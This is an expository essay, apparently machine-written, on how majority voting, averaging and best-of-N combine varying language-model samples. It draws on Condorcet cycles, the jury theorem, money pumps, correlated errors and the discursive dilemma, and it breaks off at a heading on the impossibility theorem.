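# Aggregating inconsistent language-model samples into coherent choices

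## What would it mean for a system built on inconsistent samples to choose coherently?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it answers a question by computing a continuation. It often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. For example, it may recommend one supplier on the first try and another on the second. Many developers therefore collect several answers and combine them into one, for instance by taking a vote or by scoring the answers and keeping the best. The user then sees the combined answer, or the software acts on it.

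Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and much of it also applies when each vote is an answer sampled from a language model. The theory goes back at least to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who showed in 1785 that voters whose individual preferences are consistent can still produce an inconsistent collective decision.

### Why one prompt gives many answers

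A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far (the prompt, to begin with) it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets out:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software then picks the next token in what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random draw, adds the token to the text and repeats.

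Suppose the answer is a single token, "A" or "B", and the logit of A is higher by 1. The software picks A about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 62% at temperature 2, and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the figure approaches 100%. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, there are hundreds of draws instead of one, and a different word early on can lead to a different argument and conclusion.

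Some randomness remains even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature zero and with identical prompts, gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. These figures count differences in wording, and differently worded texts can reach the same answer, so they overstate how often the choice itself changes. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes the remaining variation to hardware factors, such as the way graphics processors run calculations in parallel, and notes that users cannot set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 at all. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across processors and batch sizes and found negligible shifts for probabilities near 0 or 1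 but significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8, so the hardware matters most when the choice is already close.

Here, a *sample* is one answer drawn at random from a model for a given prompt, and the *choice probability* p(A,B) is the chance that a sample picks A when the prompt offers A and B.

### Ways of combining samples

An *aggregation rule* turns many samples into the system's single answer, choice or ranking. The simplest is a vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model reason step by step through each question 40 times. They then took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning, and called this method self-consistency. They hoped that sound reasoning would converge on the right answer while mistakes would lead to different wrong ones. The method needs answers that software can match against each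 other, such as numbers or letters, so it doesn't work for essays.

An ensemble can combine answers from several models instead of repeated samples from one. The idea is that separately trained models will make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues called their method a "self-ensemble" because every vote comes from a single model.

Voting is an *ordinal* rule, meaning it uses only how each sample ranks the options, in this case which one it picked. *Cardinal* rules also use numbers, most often by averaging them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini for the probability that each option in a science question was correct, then averaged those probabilities over as many as 32 samples. Systems can average ratings out of ten in the same way. The choice of rule can greatly affect accuracy, even when the answers come from the same model. On a benchmark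 of school mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues got 74.4% right with a plain majority vote and 59.9% when they weighted each answer by the raw probability of its text.

In best-of-N, the system draws N candidate answers and returns the one that a *scorer* rates highest. The scorer may be a reward model (a program that predicts how people would rate an answer), a verifier that checks the work, or another language model acting as judge. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts a learned verifier, which scores the reasoning itself, with self-consistency, which counts only the final answers. Because the scorer chooses among the samples, any incoherence in its ratings carries over into the system's choices.

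Debate lets the samples influence one another. Several models, or several copies of one, read each other's answers, argue and revise before a vote or a judge determines the final answer. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a related design in which a planner, an executor and a critic have conflicting goals, and work proceeds only if none of them vetoes it. "Coherence" there means that the output forms a unified whole, which is a looser idea than the one below.

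### The parts of coherence

The standard conditions on rational preference apply to groups as readily as to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) allows the holder of a preference to be an individual or a collective, and *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), a psychology paper, states its central condition for "a person, group, or society". So it makes sense to ask whether a whole system chooses coherently, even if its individual samples are inconsistent. A system can meet some of the conditions and fail others.

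*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the system either ranks one above the other or treats them as equal. A vote satisfies this easily, since any count yields a majority or a tie. But Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. A system that insists on an answer therefore achieves completeness partly by counting random picks as votes. Completeness is also the condition people most often do without. Someone who knows she likes A best of five things doesn't need to rank the other four.

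*Absence of cycles* means that the system never picks A over B, B over C and C over A. It is slightly weaker than transitivity, which also governs ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each such pair is a tie, yet the first cup is clearly better than the last. These preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle. A system that declares a tie whenever its vote is close could easily behave like this, and it would do much less harm than a system whose choices form cycles.

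*Menu independence* means that the choice between two options does not change when a third is added or removed. Voting can violate it even when every sample's ranking of the options stays the same. *Compare to Correct* (2026) gives a tally of seven samples in which three pick A, two pick B and two pick C, so A wins. If C is removed and both samples that picked it have B as their next choice, B beats A by four to three. The system has then switched from A to B because an option it had not chosen was removed. If at least one of those two samples has A as its next choice, A still wins. The tally does not show which case holds, because it records only each sample's first choice.

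The last condition is *stability under reordering and rewording*. A system should give the same reply to "A or B?" and "B or A?", and to two phrasings with the same meaning. Researchers can test for this. Chawla and colleagues put every pair of options to their models in both orders and under four wordings, with random labels on the options. In everyday use, a system generally gets each question in only one order and one wording, so a dependence on either can go unnoticed.

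These properties don't make a system's choices good. A rule that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically is useless, even though its preferences are complete, free of cycles and unaffected by the menu, the order of the options or the phrasing around them.

### What a cycle costs

The classic argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector; here the trader is software that draws a batch of samples on each offer and accepts if the majority favours the swap. Suppose its majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it starts with A. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and 10 cents, and the software accepts. It then pays another 10 cents to swap C for B, and another 10 cents to swap B for A. The software now has A again but has lost 30 cents, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

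The argument depends on two assumptions. It must be possible to combine the options with money, and for every swap the chooser prefers, there must be some fee, however small, that it will pay. For a voting system, the second assumption means that a majority must still favor the swap when a fee is mentioned. A 51 to 49 majority might not hold, while a two-to-one majority can lose more votes before the outcome changes.

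A more serious objection is that a sensible trader would see the trick coming. Gustafsson (2022) grants this in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The standard pump works on someone who judges each trade in isolation. In his version, where only the final swap carries a fee, a trader who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last step, where it would pay to swap B for A. Accepting B would therefore mean ending up with A minus the fee, which is worse than C, so the trader takes C and declines B.

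But a different sequence of offers can exploit even a trader with foresight. The dealer first offers A for a small fee. If the trader declines, the dealer offers B. If the trader declines again, it chooses between C and keeping A for free. The trader works backwards. It would take C over A at the end, so it would take B over C in the middle, and the opening choice is effectively between B and A with the fee. It prefers A by enough to pay the fee, so it pays for something it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* concludes that the fault lies in the structure of the preferences rather than in any single choice.

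The simple money pump works against systems that take a new vote on every offer and do not plan across offers. Even without a dishonest dealer, a purchasing agent of this kind will pay switching costs if it meets A, B and C in an unlucky order as prices and stock change.

### Three consistent samples that make a cycle

Condorcet's example shows how a system could come to have such preferences with only three samples. Suppose the prompt asks for a ranking of A, B and C, and the samples are A B C, B C A and C A B. Each is a valid ranking, and we then take a majority vote on each pair.

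| Pair | Sample 1: A B C | Sample 2: B C A | Sample 3: C A B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 |

The *majority relation*, the record of which option beats which, forms a cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) works through the same three rankings, and as the title indicates, the problem extends well beyond majority voting.

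Drawing more samples does not remove the cycle. If the model produces each of the three rankings a third of the time, then p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 2/3, and a thousand samples only make the cycle more certain. The proportions don't have to be equal. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the example, with varying shares, for human raters whose judgments train a model. The cycle persists as long as each of the three rankings has less than half of the total.

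A cycle in a majority relation is not in itself a contradiction. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, whose rules form a cycle without causing any problem. A cycle becomes a problem when someone needs a ranking or a best option and every option loses to another.

So a system can be inconsistent even when each of its samples is consistent. Chawla and colleagues suspect that many of the cycles researchers see in language models arise in something like this way, because one model has several consistent orderings and each sample follows one of them. A person who asks only once gets one sample and would see nothing wrong with it.

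### Inconsistent samples that make a ranking

Conversely, inconsistent samples can produce a coherent ranking. Suppose three samples each answer all three pairwise questions about A, B and C. The first picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. The second makes the opposite choice on every pair, so the two cancel. The third follows the ranking A B C, and its vote decides each pair by 2 to 1. The system ranks A above B above C, although two of its three samples were cyclic.

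In practice the inconsistency is more likely to come from scattered mistakes. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.8, p(A,C) is 0.9, and each answer is an independent draw, then one set of three answers forms a cycle 10% of the time. If each pair is instead decided by a majority of 25 samples, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand votes, even on the closer pairs. Voting helps here because the underlying probabilities already fit a single ranking. In Condorcet's example they do not, so the same voting rule makes the cycle more likely.

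### Why the system is the thing to ask about

One long-standing worry about advanced AI is that it might competently pursue a goal its makers never intended. That requires some consistency across many choices, but a model's consistency from one sample to the next may be a poor measure of the risk, because in the cases that matter a sample is often only one input to a larger system's choice. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) attributes agency to whole systems, based on how they generate actions, represent the outcomes of those actions and adapt. By that definition, the system need not be a single model, let alone a single sample from one.

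Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into *bias*, the part that repeats from sample to sample, and *variance*, the part that scatters, and called the share due to variance its error-incoherence. This share grew as models reasoned for longer, and they infer that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They also found, on the science questions, that averaging E samples divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. In a hypothetical case where squared bias contributes 0.1 to the error and variance 0.3, the error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten samples cuts the variance to 0.03, which lowers the error from 0.4 to 0.13 and the error-incoherence to 23%. The system's remaining error is then mostly bias, so it tends to make the same mistake each time.

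They doubt that this is practical for a system acting in the world, which usually cannot undo a step and try again. The system can still take a vote on a step before taking it, though this requires more computing.

Their measure also cannot detect a cycle, because it needs a correct answer to compare against and scores each question separately. In Condorcet's example, a system that polls thousands of samples will choose A over B, B over C and C over A on nearly every run. Its answers hardly vary, but a dealer could still take money from it repeatedly by trading around the cycle.

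## When does a majority of samples find the right answer?

The 1785 work in which Condorcet described voting cycles also contains a more encouraging result, his jury theorem. It applies to questions with a correct answer, such as a sum or a date, where each vote is right or wrong regardless of the system's other choices.

### The jury theorem

Suppose an odd number N of voters choose between two answers, each votes for the right one with probability p, and the votes are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

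$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

Each term is the chance of exactly k right votes, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three votes, about 79% with 15 and about 98% with 101. As N grows, this figure approaches 100% for any p above one half and zero for any p below it. At p = 0.4, the majority of 15 votes is right only 21% of the time.

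The closer p, the chance that a single sample is right, is to one half, the more votes a majority needs to be reliable. By a standard bound that Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) use in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, the chance that a majority of N votes is wrong is at most $e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$. Halving the distance between p and one half therefore quadruples the votes needed for the same guarantee.

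With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need half the votes. It only has to be more likely than any other single answer. Suppose a model solves a maths problem 30% of the time, and its mistakes scatter over many wrong answers, none with more than 10%. A large enough vote will almost always return the right answer, although most samples are wrong. If one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time, a large vote returns that answer instead. (Strictly, this is a plurality vote, but the literature on language models usually calls it majority voting.)

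Self-consistency relies on this version of the theorem. When Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, voting substantially outperformed a single answer built by choosing the most probable token at each step. This is consistent with their hope that incorrect samples would give different wrong answers. The later experiments below examine cases where they don't.

### One model, many samples

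Samples from one model are independent once the prompt is fixed, so the theorem applies to each question separately. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most frequent answer to that question. Accuracy across a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions for which that answer is right. This limit can be higher or lower than the accuracy of a single sample.

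In a hypothetical set of two-answer questions, a sample is right with probability 0.9 on 40% of the questions and 0.45 on the other 60%.

| Samples per question | Accuracy on the easier 40% | Accuracy on the harder 60% | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 63% |
| 3 | 97% | 43% | 64% |
| 15 | almost 100% | 35% | 61% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 16% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 40% |

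A single sample is right 63% of the time, but unlimited voting lowers accuracy to 40%. A majority vote of three samples helps slightly, because accuracy rises quickly on the easier questions and falls slowly on the harder ones. The result depends heavily on accuracy on the harder questions. If that were 0.55 instead of 0.45, one sample would be right 69% of the time and unlimited voting would reach 100%.

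Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They had language models check whether a research report or a coding agent's log met a written requirement, and compared the yes-or-no verdicts with human labels. Six models then judged a subset of the items up to nine times each. On the coding logs, nine votes raised the scores of five models by 0.6 to 4.0 points, and most of the gain usually came by the fifth vote. The sixth model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine.

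Peng and colleagues then sorted this model's coding items by how often a single call was right. On the 80.2% of items where it was right more than half the time, voting brought accuracy close to 100%. On the remaining 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. They used the same nine runs to sort the items and to vote, so accuracy with nine votes had to be zero on this second group. The split therefore illustrates the mechanism well but doesn't test it independently.

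Voting is more likely to do harm on harder questions. For *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from each of two small models on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Before analysing 151 of the questions, Bahuguna registered a prediction that voting would lower the chance of a right answer on at least a third of them, and this held for both models.

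Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Both findings can be true because a question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most ten points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70. The averages are the better measure of the total score, because the count of harmed questions treats a one-point loss the same as the worst loss, 47 points. Llama's starting accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are weak evidence about models that can do the task.

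Voting changes fewer answers when the model is stronger. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, took five samples per question from eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The six larger models gave five identical answers on 89% to 95% of the questions, and voting added 0.4 to 1.7 points to their accuracies, which were already between 94% and 98%. The two small models gave five identical answers on only 35% and 45% of the questions, and voting added 3.9 and 4.9 points. For one of them, voting corrected 98 wrong first answers and replaced 58 correct ones with wrong ones.

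Ku concludes that the larger models' errors are deterministic, meaning that a model that misses a question usually gives the same wrong answer all five times. GPT-5 doesn't fit this description well. Voting corrected 18 of the roughly 28 mistakes in its first samples and didn't turn any right answers into wrong ones. But GPT-5 scored 98.8% in a separate run with one sample per question, almost the same as the 99.0% it reached by voting, so much of the gain may come from an unlucky set of first samples.

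The answer format also matters. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models of up to 20 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, asking for the answer before a short explanation. Going from two samples to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the set. Two of the models reason before answering regardless of the prompt, and going from one sample to 30 raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Accuracy for the other eleven changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. The small average gain therefore applies mainly to models that answer straight away, whereas self-consistency was designed for models that reason first.

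### Agreement on a wrong answer

Voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, but using agreement among samples to decide how many to vote over did not raise accuracy in Bahuguna's test. The rule drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen, against 36.9% for always voting over 64, and did no better for Llama. Even where agreement was highest, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. The rule did save computing, using 63% to 71% of the samples that always voting over 64 would need.

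In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest explanation for why samples agree so strongly on a wrong answer, which is that the model is especially likely to give one particular wrong answer to a question and each sample independently tends toward it. For each of several batches of samples per question, they used the other batches to estimate how often the model gives each answer, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. They compared the agreement in simulated votes that produced a wrong answer with the agreement in real votes that did.

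For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 answers came from a public dataset with its own sampling procedure, and Zhang and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from their data whether the model or the procedure caused the difference. When they allowed the answer frequencies to vary from batch to batch, the simulation could account for the rest of GPT-4.1's agreement.

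Most wrong majorities can thus be explained by the model's most common answer being wrong, without any sample influencing another. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but no information about whether the most common one is true. A near-unanimous vote is therefore good evidence only if the model's most common answers are usually right on questions of that kind.

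### How many votes is a vote worth?

People often describe the same problem in terms of correlated errors. Suppose each of N votes has variance v, and any two votes have correlation r. The variance of the vote share (the fraction of votes that are right) is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[Nv + N(N-1)rv\right] = \frac{v\,(1+(N-1)r)}{N}$$

Independent votes numbering n would give a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of votes*:

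$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Eight votes with r = 0.3 count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. Adding more votes never raises the effective number above 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

Samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, but their correctness is correlated across questions. If one sample is right, the question is probably easy, so another sample is probably right too. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that this correlation, r, equals the variance of accuracy across questions divided by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is average accuracy. It measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the questions. In their experiments r averaged 0.78, and a team of 30 samples was equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent votes.

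The formula describes the variance of the vote share and can mislead if read as a forecast of accuracy. In the example with easier and harder questions, r is about 0.21, so the vote share from unlimited samples has the same variance as that from 4.8 independent votes. A majority of five independent votes, each with accuracy 0.63, would be right 73% of the time. The majority of unlimited samples was right only 40% of the time, because the votes converge on the wrong answer for most of the questions. A lower r does not guarantee a more accurate vote either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of one model from 0.2 to 1.0, the correlation fell but accuracy under voting stayed the same, because the added variety was in the wrong answers.

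In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tried to lower the correlation between voters by giving them different instructions. The test was AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and a five-hour limit. In the baseline system, gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times with the same instructions, and a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts picked the answer. This system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. In three mixed teams, some attempts had instructions to begin with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. These teams solved 40, 40 and 38 problems.

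Each mixture had a single run, and all the scores are within one standard deviation of the baseline. They show no sign of a benefit, but they are too few to support the claim in *Model Capability Dominates* that more diversity makes results worse. The choice of model mattered far more. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts per problem, averaged 31.0.

Nitarach explains the failure partly by arguing that the attempts were already uncorrelated, since an estimate of r was negative in all 19 cases where the formula gave a value. But the estimate takes both the accuracy and the correlation from the votes on a single problem, so it reduces to −1/(N−1) whatever the votes were. For eight attempts, that is always −0.143. The other explanation, that the new instructions may have made individual attempts slightly worse, is more plausible, since teams that used only one of the alternative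 strategies solved 37, 39 and 36 problems.

### Pools of different models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether the members of an ensemble make different mistakes. The ensemble had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 items.

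The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, better than the average judge (about 67.5%) but barely better than the best one (71.8%). On a second set of questions of the same kind, the majority scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%.

Kohli also simulated a panel whose members vote independently but have the same individual error rates, adjusted for item difficulty. That panel would have been right about 94% of the time. The real judges were all wrong together on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In about half of these cases, the judges saw a contradiction where most people did not, so some of the shared errors may be disagreements with the annotators. The judges would then be less wrong than their scores suggest,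 but they would be no more independent. Judges from the same company were only slightly more alike than judges from different companies.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar pattern in mixed teams. They chose the five-model team that did best on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. It scored 83.2%, which was 22.1 points above its average member and 3.6 points below its strongest. Weak voters can make a majority less accurate than its strongest member. With two possible answers and independent votes, a majority of three models with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 is right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the first model alone.

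Mixing models worked better when the answer was a number. In the same study, models estimated quantities that are hard to look up, and each team's estimate was the geometric mean of its members' guesses. For teams of samples from one model, about 87% of the squared error came from bias that every sample shared, so averaging five samples cut the typical error by only about 6%. A team of five models from different developers had an average error 25.8% below that of its typical member, and it also beat its best member. Averaging lets one model's overestimate offset another's underestimate, while a vote must pick one of the fixed answers.

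### Can a better rule recover the lost accuracy?

A natural reply to these results is that counting every vote equally wastes information. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) develop this reply in *Beyond Majority Voting*. If voter i has accuracy $x_i$ and there are K possible answers, they give the vote a weight of

$$w_i = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}$$

and choose the answer with the largest total. They prove that no other rule does better on average if the voters' answers are independent given the right answer. In the example of three models, the weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the rule always follows the strongest model and is right 90% of the time.

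The weights require the models' accuracies, which are usually measured on questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues instead use *second-order information*, meaning how often the voters agree with one another across many questions. Agreement can reveal accuracy. With two possible answers, two models with accuracies x and y agree with probability xy + (1−x)(1−y). The strong model in the example would agree with each weak one 58% of the time, and the two weak ones would agree with each other 52% of the time. If all three models are better than chance, only the accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 fit these figures.

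This calculation fails when models share mistakes. Suppose the two weak models make many of the same errors and agree 80% of the time, while everything else stays the same. Because they agree so often, the calculation now estimates that each weak model is 89% accurate and the strong model only 60%. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to cases where the votes are not independent, and report that their rules consistently beat majority voting on several datasets, including one from a maternal health programme. Whether these rules help a particular pool of models will depend on how much of the models' agreement comes from shared errors.

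Kohli's panel is a hard case for such rules. An established method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone scored 70.7% on the first set of items, below the 72.0% of a plain majority. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on items with known answers gave 72.2%. Across four datasets, no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel. That benchmark is demanding because it assumes an independence the judges didn't have, but the gains over a plain majority were also small, at less than one point.

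Reweighting has even less information to use when all the samples come from one model, because every sample has the same expected accuracy and so gets the same weight. Ai and colleagues conclude that majority voting is the best rule in this case. Their proof assumes that votes are independent given the right answer, but this assumption fails when questions differ in difficulty. In the earlier example, a very large vote splits about 90 to 10 on the easier questions and 55 to 45 on the harder ones, where the majority is wrong. A rule that took the minority answer whenever the vote was close would be right every time. But finding this rule requires testing it on questions with known answers, and it would do worse than majority voting on any set where the majority is usually right in close votes.

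The right answer is often among the samples. In experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, at least one of 30 samples was right on a larger share of questions than the vote was, by 4.8 to 20.1 percentage points depending on the question set. To find the right answers that the vote misses, a system needs some way of checking answers other than counting how often each one appears.

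## How does pooling beliefs differ from pooling preferences?

The voting experiments described so far all scored the result against an answer key, which makes sense only if the question has a right answer. But people also ask models which of two job offers to accept or which design looks better, and some of these questions have no right answer. For those, a tally of samples means something different, because it can't be evidence of which answer is correct.

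### Two readings of the same vote

On the *epistemic* reading, samples are noisy evidence about a fact. An aggregation rule is then an estimator, judged by how often it is right. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Young (1988) reads Condorcet this way, with voters who look for the best decision but sometimes make mistakes. Condorcet argued that an option that beats every other by a simple majority is the most likely to be best, but Young points out that this is not always true.

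Suppose a system asks 25 samples about each pair of three suppliers, and each answer is right with probability 0.6, independently of the rest. A beats B by 13 to 12, A beats C by 13 to 12, and B beats C by 20 to 5. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a ranking is proportional to $1.5^k$, where k is the number of votes that match it and 1.5 is 0.6/0.4. The ranking A B C matches 46 votes, B A C matches 45, B C A matches 44, and no other ranking matches more than 31. A B C is therefore the most likely ranking, but B comes first in the next two. As a result, B has a 53% chance of being the best supplier, against 47% for A, even though A wins both its votes. If each answer were right with probability 0.7, A would lead by 62% to 38%.

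Borda's rule adds up the votes an option wins across all its pairs. B gets 32 votes and A gets 26, so the rule picks B. Young notes that Borda's rule sometimes gives the more accurate estimate of the best option. He credits Condorcet with a different rule for finding the most likely ranking, now known as Kemeny's rule, which a later section covers.

On the *preference* reading, samples express competing values. One weighs price heavily and another reliability, and which supplier is best depends on the weighting. The samples therefore have no accuracy, such as 0.6, to put into the formula. We can only ask whether the rule is fair and whether its choices are coherent.

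The same calculation can be used to pool either beliefs or preferences. To train a reward model, for example, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a score to each answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that this method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. They show that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers exactly as Borda's voting rule would. If the raters differ in their values, a developer who thinks she is measuring quality is in effect holding a vote. Her voting rule is defensible but not neutral, because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject.

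It is less clear why a system should be fair to samples. Equal weight makes sense if the spread of samples represents disagreement among the people the system serves, but samples may do this badly. If samples are instead treated as beliefs about a correct answer, equal weight is right when they are all equally accurate, without any appeal to fairness.

### Telling the two apart

One way to tell whether a question is about facts or values is to imagine that every sample had all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. The question is factual if the samples would then have to agree, and it involves values if they could still differ. Next year's rainfall is a factual question by this test, even though nobody can check the answer yet.

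A system can approximate this test by changing the prompt. Suppose its samples split 60 to 40 between two suppliers. If adding both suppliers' delivery records to the prompt removes the split, the samples probably differed on facts. If adding an instruction to prioritize price removes it, they probably differed in how they weighted the criteria. A split that remains after both changes may reflect neither, because some samples may be random picks. The size of the split is a poor guide to its cause, since samples can divide evenly on a hard integral and agree unanimously on a matter of taste.

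Many moral questions mix the two. Whether a hospital should give its last intensive-care bed to the older or the younger patient depends partly on a factual question, each patient's chance of survival, and partly on whether age should count. A system can pool the samples' answers to these parts separately. Philosophers dispute whether the second part has a right answer. If it does, samples may be evidence about it, but there are no known answers to check whether they are right more often than wrong. If they are wrong more often, the jury theorem implies that taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If the question has no right answer, the vote shows which attitude the model expresses most often. Either way, a 90% majority does not amount to 90% confidence in the answer.

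Aesthetic questions are sometimes easier to convert into factual ones. "Which logo is better?" has no agreed answer, but a survey could settle "Which logo would most customers prefer?" The new wording gives the samples a fact to estimate, though it also makes majority taste the standard. Kohli's answer key set a similar standard by using the annotators' majority label.

### When pooled beliefs contradict each other

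The truth contains no contradictions, but pooled answers to factual questions can still be incoherent, because a system often votes on several questions whose answers constrain one another. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example about the year 2050. Let p be the claim that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration, and q the claim that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. "If p then q" counts as false only when p is true and q is false. Here three samples replace their three experts.

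| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | True | True | True |
| Sample 2 | True | False | False |
| Sample 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Even when each sample is consistent, the majority can accept p, accept "if p then q" and reject q. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. Most judges may find that a contract was valid, most that the defendant broke it, and most that the defendant is not liable.

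More samples don't help if the model produces the three patterns equally often. But because the truth is consistent, a very large vote of independent samples can contradict itself only if the samples aren't competent, meaning right more often than wrong, on at least one question. Dietrich and List prove that if independent voters are competent on every question, the chance of an inconsistent result shrinks to zero as their number grows. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that language models commonly concentrate probability on a single wrong answer, and competence fails when this happens.

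The contradiction comes from turning each share into a yes or a no. As probabilities, the shares 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are consistent, and averaging consistent probability distributions always gives a consistent distribution. But averaging can break a relation that holds in every sample. Suppose the failures of two machines are independent under each of two samples. One sample gives each failure a probability of 0.9, and so gives both failing a probability of 0.81. The other gives 0.1 and 0.01. The averages are 0.5 for each failure and 0.41 for both, but independence would require 0.25 for both.

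Estimates of linked quantities have the same problem. In another example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) | Product of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion | 2,900 billion |
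| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion | 2,756 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion | 3,090 billion |

The two average figures differ by about 74 billion, which is the negative of the covariance between the first two columns. Experts who expect more workers also expect less output from each, so the average of the products is lower than the product of the averages. Averages do preserve sums, but medians may not. If three samples estimate two costs as 0 and 5, 1 and 1, and 5 and 0, the median of each cost is 1, but the median total is 5.

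### The impossibility theorem

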